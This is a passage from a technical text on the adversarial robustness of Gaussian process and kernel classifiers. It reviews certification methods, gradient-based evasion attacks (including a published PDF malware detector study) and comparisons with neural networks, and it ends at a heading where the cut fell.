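A Gaussian process classifier is a kernel classifier that outputs a probability for each class. A guarantee can therefore bound how much an adversary can change these probabilities, as well as prove that the decision is stable.

The classifier treats the score at each input as uncertain. Training starts from a probability distribution over score functions, in which the kernel sets how strongly the scores of two inputs are correlated, and adjusts that distribution to fit the labels. Afterwards the score at an input x has an approximately normal distribution. Its mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of kernels, like the score of an SVM, and its variance is

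V(x) = k(x, x) − r(x)ᵀR r(x),

where r(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and R is a fixed matrix. With a Gaussian kernel, the variance is lowest near the training inputs and rises to k(x, x) far away from them.

A link function, which rises from 0 to 1, converts scores into probabilities, and the classifier averages it over the distribution of the score. With the probit link Φ(λf), where f is the score and λ a fixed scale, the average has a simple formula:

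probability of the positive class = Φ(μ(x) / √(1/λ² + V(x))).

Patane, Blaas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* that, with two classes, the sign of the mean determines the decision and the variance only moves the probability towards one half. For example, with λ = 1 and a mean of 2, the probability is 97.7% if the variance is 0 and 84.1% if the variance is 3. If the mean is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the variance.

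Bounding the mean is therefore enough to prove that a two-class decision is stable when the threshold is 50%, and the methods for other kernel classifiers apply directly to the mean. Some systems use a different threshold, however. A spam filter that blocks e-mails with a spam probability of at least 90% would block the first e-mail in the example and deliver the second, although both have the same mean. A guarantee about the probability has to cover the variance too.

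*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) defines two guarantees for a region T around an input. The classifier is δ-robust if the class probabilities change by at most δ anywhere in T, and safe if the most probable class stays the same throughout T. Both can be checked using the lowest and highest class probabilities in T, which the paper's method computes to any chosen accuracy.

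### Bounding the probability over a region

The method first bounds the mean over T. For each training input, it encloses the kernel value between that input and x between two linear functions. Summing these functions with the coefficients α gives lower and upper bounds on the mean, which can be minimised and maximised in closed form. Because the functions all depend on the same x, the bounds keep some of the cancellation that interval arithmetic loses.

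Bounding the variance takes more work. The upper bound requires solving a convex quadratic problem, which standard software can do. The exact minimum is NP-hard to find, so the method instead computes a lower bound by solving 2n + 1 linear programs, where n is the number of training inputs. Blaas and colleagues used 1,000 training inputs, which means 2,001 linear programs for every region.

For the probit link, the formula above turns these ranges into a range of probabilities. Suppose the mean lies between 0.6 and 2 and the variance between 0.2 and 3, again with λ = 1. The lowest possible probability combines the lowest mean with the highest variance, which gives Φ(0.6/√4) = 61.8%. The highest combines the highest mean with the lowest variance, which gives Φ(2/√1.2) = 96.6%. The decision is stable because even the lower limit exceeds 50%. If the lowest mean were −0.4, the lowest probability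 would combine it with the lowest variance instead, since a higher variance would move the probability up towards one half.

The logistic link has no such formula, so the method divides the line of possible scores into N intervals. On an interval from a to b, the link is at least its value at a and at most its value at b. To get a lower limit, the method multiplies the value at a by the smallest probability that any allowed mean and variance give to the interval, then adds up these products over all the intervals. The upper limit is calculated the same way, using the value at b and the largest probability.

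### Splitting the region

These limits are sound but may be far apart, because the lowest mean and the highest variance usually occur at different inputs. Branch and bound narrows the gap by dividing T into smaller boxes. To find the lowest probability in T, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take the box with the smallest lower limit and compute new limits for its mean, variance and probability.
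2. Evaluate the classifier at a few inputs in the box. The true minimum can't be higher than the lowest probability found so far.
3. If the gap between the two limits for the box is still larger than the tolerance ε, cut the box in two.
4. Stop when the smallest lower limit over all the boxes is within ε of the lowest probability found.

The limits are valid at every stage, so a user can stop early. A user who only wants to know whether the decision is stable can stop as soon as the lower limit passes 50% or the probability at an evaluated input falls below 50%.

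For the classifier with coefficients of 10 and −9 from the previous section, neither interval arithmetic nor Lagrangian relaxation could prove the score positive when applied to the whole input range from −1 to 1. A program that uses plain interval arithmetic and halves every piece it can't settle proves the score positive throughout the range after dividing it into 30 pieces.

The algorithm always finishes because the mean and variance change at a bounded rate. In a small enough box they are almost constant, so the upper and lower bounds on the probability nearly coincide. For the logistic link, dividing the scores into intervals adds an error of at most 1/N. Blaas and colleagues choose N = 2/ε (100 for ε = 0.02), which keeps this error within ε/2, and then a box size r small enough that variation within the box adds at most another ε/2. Boxes smaller than r need no further splitting, and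 T divides into finitely many of them.

That number can be enormous, though. If the adversary can change d features and each range needs m pieces, there are m^d boxes. Thirty pieces for each of ten pixels would make about 590 trillion boxes. This is a worst case, since the algorithm doesn't split large boxes where the limits are already tight, but the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of features the adversary may change. With more than two classes, it also grows exponentially with the number of classes.

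### How branch and bound performed

Blaas and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two features, on a spam dataset with 11 features, and on handwritten 3s and 8s shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. On the digits, the adversary could change only a few selected pixels, at most ten of the 196 in the timing tests.

Average running times on a laptop, with a tolerance of 0.025, depended heavily on the size of the change allowed. When each pixel's value could change by up to 0.25 in either direction, the time rose from under 5 seconds for a few pixels to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. When the limit was 0.125, ten pixels took a few seconds. With five pixels and the larger limit, the average stayed under 2 seconds even when the tolerance was tightened to 0.01.

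They also compared the method with GPFGS, a version of the fast gradient sign method for Gaussian processes, on four inputs. Branch and bound found a decision-changing perturbation for all four. GPFGS found one only for the e-mail, where the classifier was almost linear. It failed on both digits even when the selected pixels could take any value. At the artificial input, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so following it could not work. Four chosen inputs can't show how often gradient attacks fail like this, and an attack that takes many steps might do better. But the results show that inferring robustness from a failed gradient attack can badly overestimate it.

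Blaas and colleagues also measured the range of probabilities near each of 50 test inputs from each dataset, using two ways of approximating the distribution of the scores. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution at the most probable scores, while expectation propagation fits the mean and variance more globally. Expectation propagation gave ranges about five times narrower on the artificial data and the digits, but the difference was smaller on spam. It was also closer to a slow, more accurate reference method on all three datasets. They conclude that better approximations make the classifier more robust.

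That conclusion holds for their measure, but a narrow range of probabilities doesn't guarantee stable decisions. A classifier that always outputs 50.1% or 49.9% has a range of at most 0.2 percentage points, yet an adversary may still be able to flip its decisions easily.

The later paper by Patane and colleagues extends the method to regression, more kernels and sparse models, which replace the training set with a few representative points. Both papers give guarantees that hold with certainty for the trained classifier. The earlier *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) instead gives an upper bound on the probability that a score function drawn from the trained distribution changes too much near the input.

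### A bound for every possible input

Branch and bound has to run again for each new input. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, derive a guarantee that is computed once and covers every possible input. It applies to binary classification when every input feature has a limited range, here scaled to run from 0 to 1.

In these guarantees, the size of a perturbation is the number of features it changes, however large each change is. Researchers call this count the L0 "norm", although it isn't strictly a norm. It suits cases where an attacker controls only part of the input, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or rewriting a few words of a spam message.

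The guarantee concerns confident misclassification. Smith and colleagues call an input confidently classified if its mean score is above the 95th percentile of the training inputs' mean scores or below the 5th. Let t be the distance between these two thresholds. An attacker who wants to turn a confident decision into the opposite confident decision must shift the mean score by at least t. The derivation finds the smallest number of features that could do so:

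1. Choose one feature and let it move between any two values while the others stay fixed. A Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor for that feature and one for all the others. The change in the mean is therefore a sum of Gaussian bumps in the other features, each multiplied by the change in its own factor.
2. Replace each of those changes with the largest increase its training input could contribute. The new sum is an upper limit on the true change, wherever the other features happen to be.
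3. Bound the highest point of this sum by evaluating it on a grid. With grid spacing s, length scale l and q dimensions, the true peak is at most the highest grid value divided by exp(−qs²/(8l²)). The worst case is a single bump centred as far as possible from every grid point.
4. Repeat this for every feature and both directions of movement. Sort the limits from largest to smallest and add them up until the total reaches t. The number of features in the total is the fewest an attacker could need.

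The limits can be added in step 4 because each one holds from any starting point, so it still applies after the attacker has changed other features.

A full grid is impossible in hundreds of dimensions, so Smith and colleagues project the centres of the bumps onto a few principal components before step 3. Projection never moves two points further apart, so with positive weights it cannot lower the peak, and the limit remains valid.

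Step 2 can be very loose, because it gives every training input its best case even when no single movement could achieve them all. Suppose four training inputs with coefficients of 1 lie in a row, far enough apart that their bumps barely overlap. Moving along the row can raise the score by only about 1, but step 2 adds up all four peaks and gives 4. Cutting the row into three slices, and requiring the movement to start in the first and end in the last, lowers the limit for such movements to about 1.5. The algorithm has to check every run of neighbouring slices, so the time grows with the square of their number. (Slicing also produces some negative bumps. The algorithm pairs each with a nearby positive one and replaces the two with a single bump that is at least as high as their sum.)

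On a dataset of credit applications, increasing the number of slices from 1 to 100 lowered the largest limit for a single feature from 2.48 to 1.88 and raised the computing time from 49 to 335 seconds. Since t was 2.13, using 1 slice gave no guarantee, while using 100 proved that an attacker must change at least two features.

The derivation leaves out the variance, but the guarantee still covers the probabilities that the full classifier outputs, as long as the two thresholds lie on opposite sides of 50%. When the variance is included, the mean must be at least as far from zero to reach a given confidence, so leaving it out can only make the guarantee more conservative.

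### Length scale and sparse approximation

For handwritten 0s and 1s at full size, with 475 pixels in use, the guarantee was sometimes large:

| Length scale | Accuracy | Distance t between thresholds | Pixels an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 12.5 | at least 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.9 | at least 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 3.5 | at least 44 |
| 46.4 | 99% | 2.5 | at least 58 |

A longer length scale makes the mean flatter, which reduces the effect of each pixel. It also brings the thresholds closer together, so the guarantee doesn't rise steadily as the length scale grows.

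These classifiers used a sparse approximation with only four representative points, called inducing points, in place of 1,000 training images. Fewer points mean fewer bumps to bound, and usually a smoother mean. The credit data show the cost of adding more:

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Distance t | Limit for one feature | Features an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | at least 2 |
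| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | at least 1 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.2 | at least 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.8 | at least 1 |

The bounds in the last three rows guarantee nothing, since every attack changes at least one feature. Smith and colleagues tried five million pairs of inputs and found that changing one feature could cause a confident misclassification in those three classifiers, so the lack of a guarantee isn't due to a loose bound. A sparse model doesn't always help, however. When the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the most they tried.

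Other comparisons suggest that the bound can be fairly tight. For another classifier of 0s and 1s, with a length scale of 4, the bound guaranteed that an attacker must change at least three pixels. The best attack on 470 confidently classified test images changed five, so the true minimum over all inputs is between three and five. The 2019 preprint by Smith and colleagues, which has the same title, gives an example with three features and t = 3.97. The bound on the shift from changing any two features was 3.94, just below t, so an attacker must change all three. The largest shift among a million random two-feature changes was 3.49.

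Smith and colleagues also compared the Gaussian process with logistic regression, whose guarantee is simple to calculate because changing a feature with a range of 1 shifts the score by at most the size of its weight. With 100 training examples, the Gaussian process's guarantee covered three changed features on the credit data, and logistic regression's covered one. On four-feature measurements of banknotes, the Gaussian process's guarantee covered two changed features and logistic regression's again covered one. On spam, neither classifier was protected against a change to even one feature.

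The Laplacian kernel did worse than the Gaussian kernel when Smith and colleagues tested both on small images of digits, enclosing the Laplacian kernel between sums of seven Gaussian kernels. The limit for one pixel was 1.88 with the Gaussian kernel, below its t of 2.44, but 5.74 with the Laplacian kernel, well above its t of 3.18. They attribute the difference partly to the approximation but mainly to the steeper slopes that the Laplacian kernel produces.

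### One input or every input

Branch and bound gives an almost exact answer, but only for an input, a set of features and a size of change chosen in advance. To cover an adversary who may pick any three of the 196 pixels in a small digit image, a user would have to run it on about 1.2 million sets of pixels. At one second each, this would take two weeks for a single image. The domain-wide bound covers every set of three pixels and every image in one calculation, and the computation it needs grows only linearly with the number of features.

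But the domain-wide bound reflects the most vulnerable input anywhere in the domain, which may look nothing like a real digit, so an ordinary image could be far more robust than the guarantee indicates. The bound also doesn't cover faint noise over the whole image, because such noise changes every pixel and so exceeds any useful limit on the number of changed pixels. Branch and bound can handle this noise in principle, but with 196 pixels the number of boxes could be unmanageable. For a two-class decision, the interval and affine bounds on SVMs are more practical against such noise, because they also apply to the Gaussian process mean.

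### Whether confident misclassification is the right event to exclude

Smith and colleagues defend their choice with the example of a self-driving car. If the car is only 55% confident that a traffic light is green, it should stop. The dangerous attack is one that turns 99% confidence in red into 99% confidence in green. This argument applies to any system that has a safe fallback when it is unsure, but not to a spam filter that delivers every message it rates less than 50% likely to be spam, because the attacker only needs to get the message just past that boundary. Even when there is a fallback, an attacker can make the car stop in traffic by making it uncertain.

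The percentile thresholds also fit the car example poorly. Smith and colleagues adopted them because strong regularisation can shrink the scores until no input reaches 95%, which would make a classifier look perfectly robust. Percentiles correct for this shrinkage, but they define confidence relative to the other training inputs. If the thresholds lie symmetrically around zero, a probability of about 74% counts as confident for the credit classifier with four inducing points, and about 54% does for one artificial dataset with eight features, where t was only 0.32. (Smith and colleagues give 2.94 as the distance between the scores for 5% and 95% under the logistic link. That is the distance from 50% to 95%, and the full distance is 5.89, but the error doesn't affect the percentile results.)

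The two thresholds are set so that only about a tenth of the training inputs lie beyond them. The guarantee doesn't directly cover the rest, which may need fewer changes. It also doesn't cover an attack that starts from a confident input and stops just across the boundary. On the credit data, such an attack needs a shift of about 1.07 if the boundary is midway between the thresholds. The limit allows a shift of 1.88 from one feature, so two changes are no longer guaranteed to be necessary. For the digit classifier with the guarantee of 76 pixels, the same calculation would guarantee at most 38.

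The limits for the individual features don't depend on t, so none of this requires a new derivation. A user can choose the two probabilities that matter for the application, convert them into scores and repeat the count. Under the logistic link, moving from 99% confidence in one class to 99% in the other requires a score shift of 9.2, while moving from 99% to an even chance requires 4.6.

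## What attacks find on kernel classifiers

The certificates for nonlinear kernels leave many inputs undecided. An attack can settle some of them by finding a perturbation that changes the decision. Most attacks on kernel classifiers use gradient descent on the score. For an input with a positive score, they repeat these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current input and move a short distance in the opposite direction.
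2. If the new input is further from the original than the size limit allows, or has pixel values outside the legal range, replace it with the nearest input that satisfies both limits.
3. Stop with a success if the score is negative, or with a failure if the score has stopped falling or the steps have run out.

Bisection over the size limit then gives an attack distance.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere, so the attack heads straight for the boundary. For a Gaussian kernel, the direction of descent is a sum of pushes and pulls from the training inputs. Those with positive coefficients push the attacked input away, and those with negative coefficients pull it closer. A training input at distance r with coefficient α acts with strength

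2γ|α| · r · exp(−γr²),

which peaks at a distance of one length scale, σ = 1/√(2γ), and then collapses. At ten length scales, the exponential is 2 × 10⁻²². Beyond about 15, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. If every training input is that far away, the computed gradient is also zero and the attack can't move.

### A gradient that points the wrong way

Even a large gradient can lead the attack away from the boundary. Consider the earlier classifier with two centres on a line, now with any value of γ:

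f(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 3)²)

The input x = −0.5 has a robust radius of 2 for every γ, because the decision always changes at x = 1.5. With γ = 1, the attack moves left, away from the positive centre at 0, because the negative centre at 3 is too far away to have much effect. The score falls from 0.78 towards zero but never becomes negative, so the attack fails at every size limit. With γ = 0.1, the centre at 3 has a stronger effect on the attack's direction than the centre at 0, and the attack moves right until it crosses the boundary.

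Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, derive the value of γ at which the direction reverses, which is ln(7)/12, or about 0.16, in this example. They describe the attack's failure as making an input less similar to its own class without making it more similar to the other. All the classifiers in the example make the same decisions, so the attack's failure at γ = 1 does not indicate greater robustness. Interval arithmetic certifies a radius of 1.5 for each classifier.

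### Evading a malware detector

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) tested gradient descent attacks on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file, and the data included 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, since deleting content can corrupt a PDF.

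Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack repeatedly added the keyword whose weight most lowered the malicious score until that keyword reached its maximum count, then moved on to the next. This is the optimal L1 attack on a linear classifier with a limited input range. Gaussian-kernel SVMs were more robust, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either.

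But Biggio and colleagues attributed the neural networks' apparent robustness to flat regions of the score, where the attack stopped after a few steps. They added a term to the attack's objective that rewards inputs in regions where harmless files are common, which gives the attack a direction to follow when the score is flat. The modified attack evaded the neural networks far more often and did significantly better against a Gaussian SVM with γ = 1. It did worse against linear SVMs, because following the score alone already worked and the extra term made the attack less direct.

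The attacker didn't need to know the trained classifier. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 other files, labelled by the target classifier, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than files made with knowledge of the trained classifier. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) likewise reports that gradient descent on a substitute reliably evades kernel classifiers.

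### Narrow kernels and a better objective

Han and Rubinstein measured how often gradient descent fails as the kernel gets narrower. They trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits and counted an attack as successful if it changed the decision within 30 steps.

| γ | Test accuracy | Attack success, 3 to 4 | Attack success, 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
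| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

As γ increases, attack success collapses while test accuracy stays the same. The distance between support vectors of opposite classes largely predicts the collapse. At a distance of 2/√γ, the kernel has fallen to 0.018. For the attack from 3 to 4, the share of support vectors with one from the opposite class within that distance dropped from 100% at γ = 0.01 to 0.3% at γ = 0.125. When the gap between the classes is wide relative to the kernel's width, the attack gets stuck in the gap.

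Han and Rubinstein conclude that a less smooth kernel makes a classifier more robust to this attack. Their own second attack rules out the stronger conclusion that the classifier itself is robust. For classifiers with one score per class, it lowers the ratio of the winning score to the runner-up's, rather than lowering the winning score alone. Written with one score per centre, the two-centre example shows why this helps. The ratio is

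exp(−γx²) / exp(−γ(x − 3)²) = exp(γ(9 − 6x)),

which falls steadily as x rises, so the attack moves towards the boundary for every γ. Moving left makes both scores tiny but increases their ratio.

On ten-class MNIST classifiers with γ = 0.5, gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of images and the ratio attack on 100%. The ratio attack also reached 100% for every γ tested between 0.01 and 10. It needed an average L1 change of about 18 on the Gaussian classifiers and about 20 on linear ones, so the narrow kernels offered no extra protection. However, when the runner-up's score is negative, the ratio no longer tracks which class leads. This limited the attack's success to 71% on USPS, a set of digits from envelopes, where gradient descent succeeded on 38%.

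### A success rate needs a distance

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, look for the smallest L2 perturbation r directly. At a smallest perturbation, the score must be just past zero, and r must be parallel to the gradient at the perturbed input. If it weren't, sliding along the boundary would shorten it. For a positive score these conditions are

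2r + μ∇f(x + r) = 0 and f(x + r) = −ε,

with an unknown μ > 0 and a tiny ε, which they set to 10⁻⁵. A standard equation solver then finds r and μ.

They report changing the decision on 100% of images from pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes, and describe the perturbations as the smallest among the methods compared. The equations don't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, because they also hold at perturbations that are shortest only among their neighbours. The solver's answer is therefore only an upper bound on the robust radius.

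The success rate is not very informative by itself because Su and Li set no limit on the size of the perturbation. They prove that some perturbation always changes the decision, since the attacker can replace the input with any training input that the classifier puts in the other class. The proof also suggests a way to check gradient attacks without using a gradient. One can take the nearest such training input and bisect along the straight line to it to find where the decision changes. In the two-centre example, this search starts at a distance of 3.5 and ends at the true radius of 2.

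### A larger comparison with neural networks

Yadav and colleagues ran a much larger study. They attacked kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and SVMs with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, and also fully connected and convolutional neural networks. They used three tabular datasets and five image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (an extension of MNIST), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. For each method, they kept the settings with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation data.

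The main attacks had full access to the model and took steps that increased the cross-entropy loss. One took 100 steps of fixed size, and the other, part of the AutoAttack suite, adapts its step size. Yadav and colleagues report the lower of the two accuracies. The table gives accuracy under the fixed-step L-infinity attack for some of their models, none adversarially trained. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet a much larger one.

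| Model | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 12/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 30.4% | 92.6% | 82.5% | 69.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 34.8% | 90.5% | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 79.2% | 62.6% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 74.4% | 49.5% |
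| LeNet | 90.5% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 80.2% | 57.6% |
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 30.7% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel classifiers lost accuracy much more slowly than the networks. The KMNIST results were more mixed. WideResNet was the most accurate model in the table at 12/255 and the least accurate at 20/255, while LeNet beat the Gaussian SVM at both perturbation sizes. The claim that kernel classifiers are consistently more robust than ordinarily trained networks is therefore too broad.

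The most striking result comes from KMNIST with a perturbation of 40/255:

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 16.2% |
| Gaussian ridge regression | 12.5% |

An appendix table lists 3.9% instead of 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM, but the difference from logistic regression is very large either way. The two networks were trained against perturbations of 16/255, and this test used perturbations two and a half times as large.

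The advantage of kernel classifiers was weaker on other data. On CIFAR-10, they beat fully connected networks by up to four percentage points on four of five class pairs, but LeNet beat them under L-infinity attacks. On Adult, a dataset of personal records, a fully connected network kept 61% accuracy under one attack, while kernel ridge regression kept 45%. Under the same attack on bank marketing records, kernel ridge regression did slightly better, with 86% accuracy to the network's 81%.

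#### The distance to the boundary, image by image

Yadav and colleagues compared models on 388 Fashion-MNIST test images that every model classified correctly. For each image, they estimated each model's L-infinity attack distance by bisection, then divided the distance for Gaussian logistic regression by the distance for each other model. For the median image, logistic regression had a larger attack distance than both adversarially trained networks. On 423 KMNIST images, its median distance was nearly twice theirs. An adversarially trained kernel classifier did best.

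These ratios compare upper bounds on the robust radii, so they don't bound the ratio of the radii in either direction. Suppose the attack distance is 0.10 for a kernel classifier and 0.05 for a network, a ratio of 2. If the network's robust radius is just under 0.05, but the attack missed a perturbation of size 0.04 that changes the kernel classifier's prediction, the network is more robust. Bisection makes such errors more likely because the search moves to larger perturbations after every failed attack.

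#### Kernel smoothness and scale

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels belong to the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν controls smoothness. The Laplacian kernel has ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν grows. For kernel ridge regression, Yadav and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell as ν rose on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, with no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. Shorter length scales generally helped the Laplacian kernel under strong attacks but somewhat reduced its ordinary accuracy. The effect of length scale on the Gaussian kernel depended more on the dataset.

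The RKHS-norm certificate reverses this ranking by smoothness, giving Laplacian kernels much smaller radii. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because the certificate is very loose for Laplacian kernels and the attack may be weak against them. In Han and Rubinstein's experiments, shortening the length scale made gradient descent fail, so the new results could reflect a more robust classifier, a less effective attack, or both.

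Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, which repeatedly retrain a kernel classifier after stretching the input space along the directions that most affect its scores. On SVHN, this raised a Gaussian classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its accuracy under an attack of size 4/255 from 46.0% to 36.1%.

### Misleading gradients in random-feature models

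A random-feature classifier approximates a kernel with many waves, each with a randomly drawn direction and frequency. It is faster to use because it doesn't compare each new input with every training input. The Gaussian kernel requires frequencies from a normal distribution, while the Laplacian kernel requires a heavy-tailed distribution that occasionally produces very large ones.

A high-frequency wave can dominate the gradient even if it barely affects the score. A wave of height 0.01 and frequency 10,000 has a slope of up to 100, but it can change the score by at most 0.02. A wave of height 1 and frequency 10 has a slope of at most 10 but can change the score by 2. The first wave therefore mostly determines the direction of an attack that follows the exact gradient.

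To detect such problems, Yadav and colleagues ran a second kind of attack, SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. It changes every pixel by a tiny random amount in one direction and then the other, compares the losses, and averages several such comparisons to estimate a slope. On KMNIST, a Laplacian random-feature classifier with 50,000 features gave these results:

| L-infinity perturbation | Accuracy, gradient attack | Accuracy, SPSA |
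|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

At 40/255, accuracy was 71% under the gradient attack, almost as high as the 73.4% for Gaussian logistic regression, but SPSA reduced it to below the 10% expected from guessing. Yadav and colleagues therefore warn against taking the gradient-attack results for these models at face value. They found no such effect in Gaussian random-feature classifiers, which became more robust as the number of features grew.

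SPSA was weaker than the gradient attacks on all the kernel classifiers without random features, and the study presents this as confirmation that their gradients are not misleading. The test is not sensitive enough to support that conclusion. On KMNIST at 40/255, SPSA left the Gaussian SVM with 58.9% accuracy, while the gradient attack left it with 3.9%. SPSA misses so many perturbations that it could easily fail to expose a gradient attack that misses somewhat fewer.

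SPSA is also poorly suited to detecting flat scores. To estimate a slope, it changed each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. That may average out very rapid waves, but if the score is flat over a wider area, the estimated slope vanishes along with the exact one. The reported SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, but not KMNIST, the dataset that gave the 73.4% figure.

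### Adversarial training by penalising slopes

For nonlinear kernels, finding the worst perturbation of every training input is too hard, so Yadav and colleagues replace that search with an approximation. In the two-class case with L-infinity perturbations, it works as follows:

1. For a small perturbation of size ε, the score changes by at most about ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁, since L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity.
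2. The logistic loss never rises by more than y·f(x) falls, so the worst-case loss is at most about the ordinary loss plus ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁.
3. Training therefore minimises the sum of these terms over the training inputs, plus the usual penalty on the RKHS norm.

The resulting problem is convex. Because the penalty depends on slopes as well as scores, the solution is a weighted sum of kernels and their derivatives at each training input, with one extra coefficient for each number in that input. For ten classes and 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this would require 471 million coefficients. Yadav and colleagues prove that the classes can share most of them, which reduces the number to about 48 million but makes the problem non-convex. Training took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression. The method requires a twice-differentiable kernel,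 which excludes the Laplacian.

Gaussian logistic regression trained at 16/255 on KMNIST had 88.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 82.4% under a gradient attack of size 20/255. Of all the models compared on Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained version had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

The method provides no certificate. Yadav and colleagues describe it as using an upper bound on the robust loss, but step 1 ignores curvature, so the true worst-case loss can be much larger. In the two-centre example with γ = 1, the slope at x = 0 has magnitude 0.0007. The approximation therefore predicts that a perturbation of 1.5 lowers the score by about 0.001, but it actually lowers the score from 1 to 0, which is exactly on the boundary.

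The penalty also flattens the score at the training inputs, and probably at nearby test inputs too. A gradient attack needs a slope to get started, so high accuracy under such an attack is weaker evidence of robustness for this classifier than for one trained without a slope penalty. Attacks that start from random points, or from training inputs of another class, would be a better test.

### How strong the evidence is

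Yadav and colleagues did not have the certificate they wanted. They acknowledge that their attacks, which were developed for neural networks, may overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers. They think an overestimate is unlikely because kernel classifiers should have smooth loss surfaces, on which gradient attacks work well.

Gradient descent can fail even on a smooth Gaussian kernel, when the score is flat or falls in the wrong direction. An attack that maximises cross-entropy loss can fail for a related reason. If a ten-class kernel classifier has no offsets, all its scores approach zero far from the training data, and the loss approaches ln 10, or about 2.3. Most correctly classified images have a lower loss, so an attack can raise it by moving an image away from the training data, where the original class may still have a slightly higher score than the others. A perturbation of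 up to 40/255 per pixel can move a 784-pixel image an L2 distance of up to 4.4. The length scales tried for kernel logistic regression ranged from 0.5 to 4, so the attack may have been able to move images far enough for this to happen.

The earlier *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (Wang, 2021) reached a less favourable conclusion about kernel classifiers, finding that they and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning and report that Gaussian and Laplacian classifiers are robust when properly tuned. They could be right, since some of their models do far better than others with the same kernel. But while low accuracy under attack is solid evidence against a model, high accuracy is only provisional evidence in its favour, because another attack might succeed.

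Under attack at 40/255, Gaussian logistic regression misclassifies at least 26.6% of KMNIST images. The share it classifies both correctly and robustly could be anywhere from 0% to 73.4%, compared with at most 28.0% for the adversarially trained LeNet. Proving that the kernel classifier is more robust would require certifying more than 28.0% of its decisions as correct and robust.

#### Different results from the same kernel

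Classifiers with the same type of kernel can have different decision boundaries. The study searched length scales up to 6 for ridge regression and SVMs but only up to 4 for logistic regression, and selected each model by its accuracy on unaltered data. The three Gaussian models may therefore have had quite different kernel widths.

The training procedures differ too. With ten classes and coefficients starting at zero, the first full step of gradient descent in logistic regression gives each training image a coefficient proportional to 0.9 for its own class and −0.1 for the others. After this step, the classifier picks the class with the greatest total similarity to the input, and its scores change gradually as the input changes. Ridge regression with a small penalty fits the training labels almost exactly, which can require large coefficients of opposite sign and make the scores change sharply.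 If the logistic regression stopped well short of an exact fit, it could actually be more robust. Its lower accuracy on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, 87.0% compared with 89.6% for the Gaussian SVM, fits this explanation.

A weaker attack would produce the same pattern. An easy test for one would be to apply the perturbations that fooled the Gaussian SVM to the logistic regression model. Perturbations often transfer between such models. Han and Rubinstein fooled Gaussian SVMs in 65% to 72% of cases using attacks built on other Gaussian SVMs, trained on separate data. If many of the transferred perturbations also fooled the logistic regression model, its 73.4% would be too high. If few did, the result would be more credible, though still unproved.

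### Comparing a certificate with an attack

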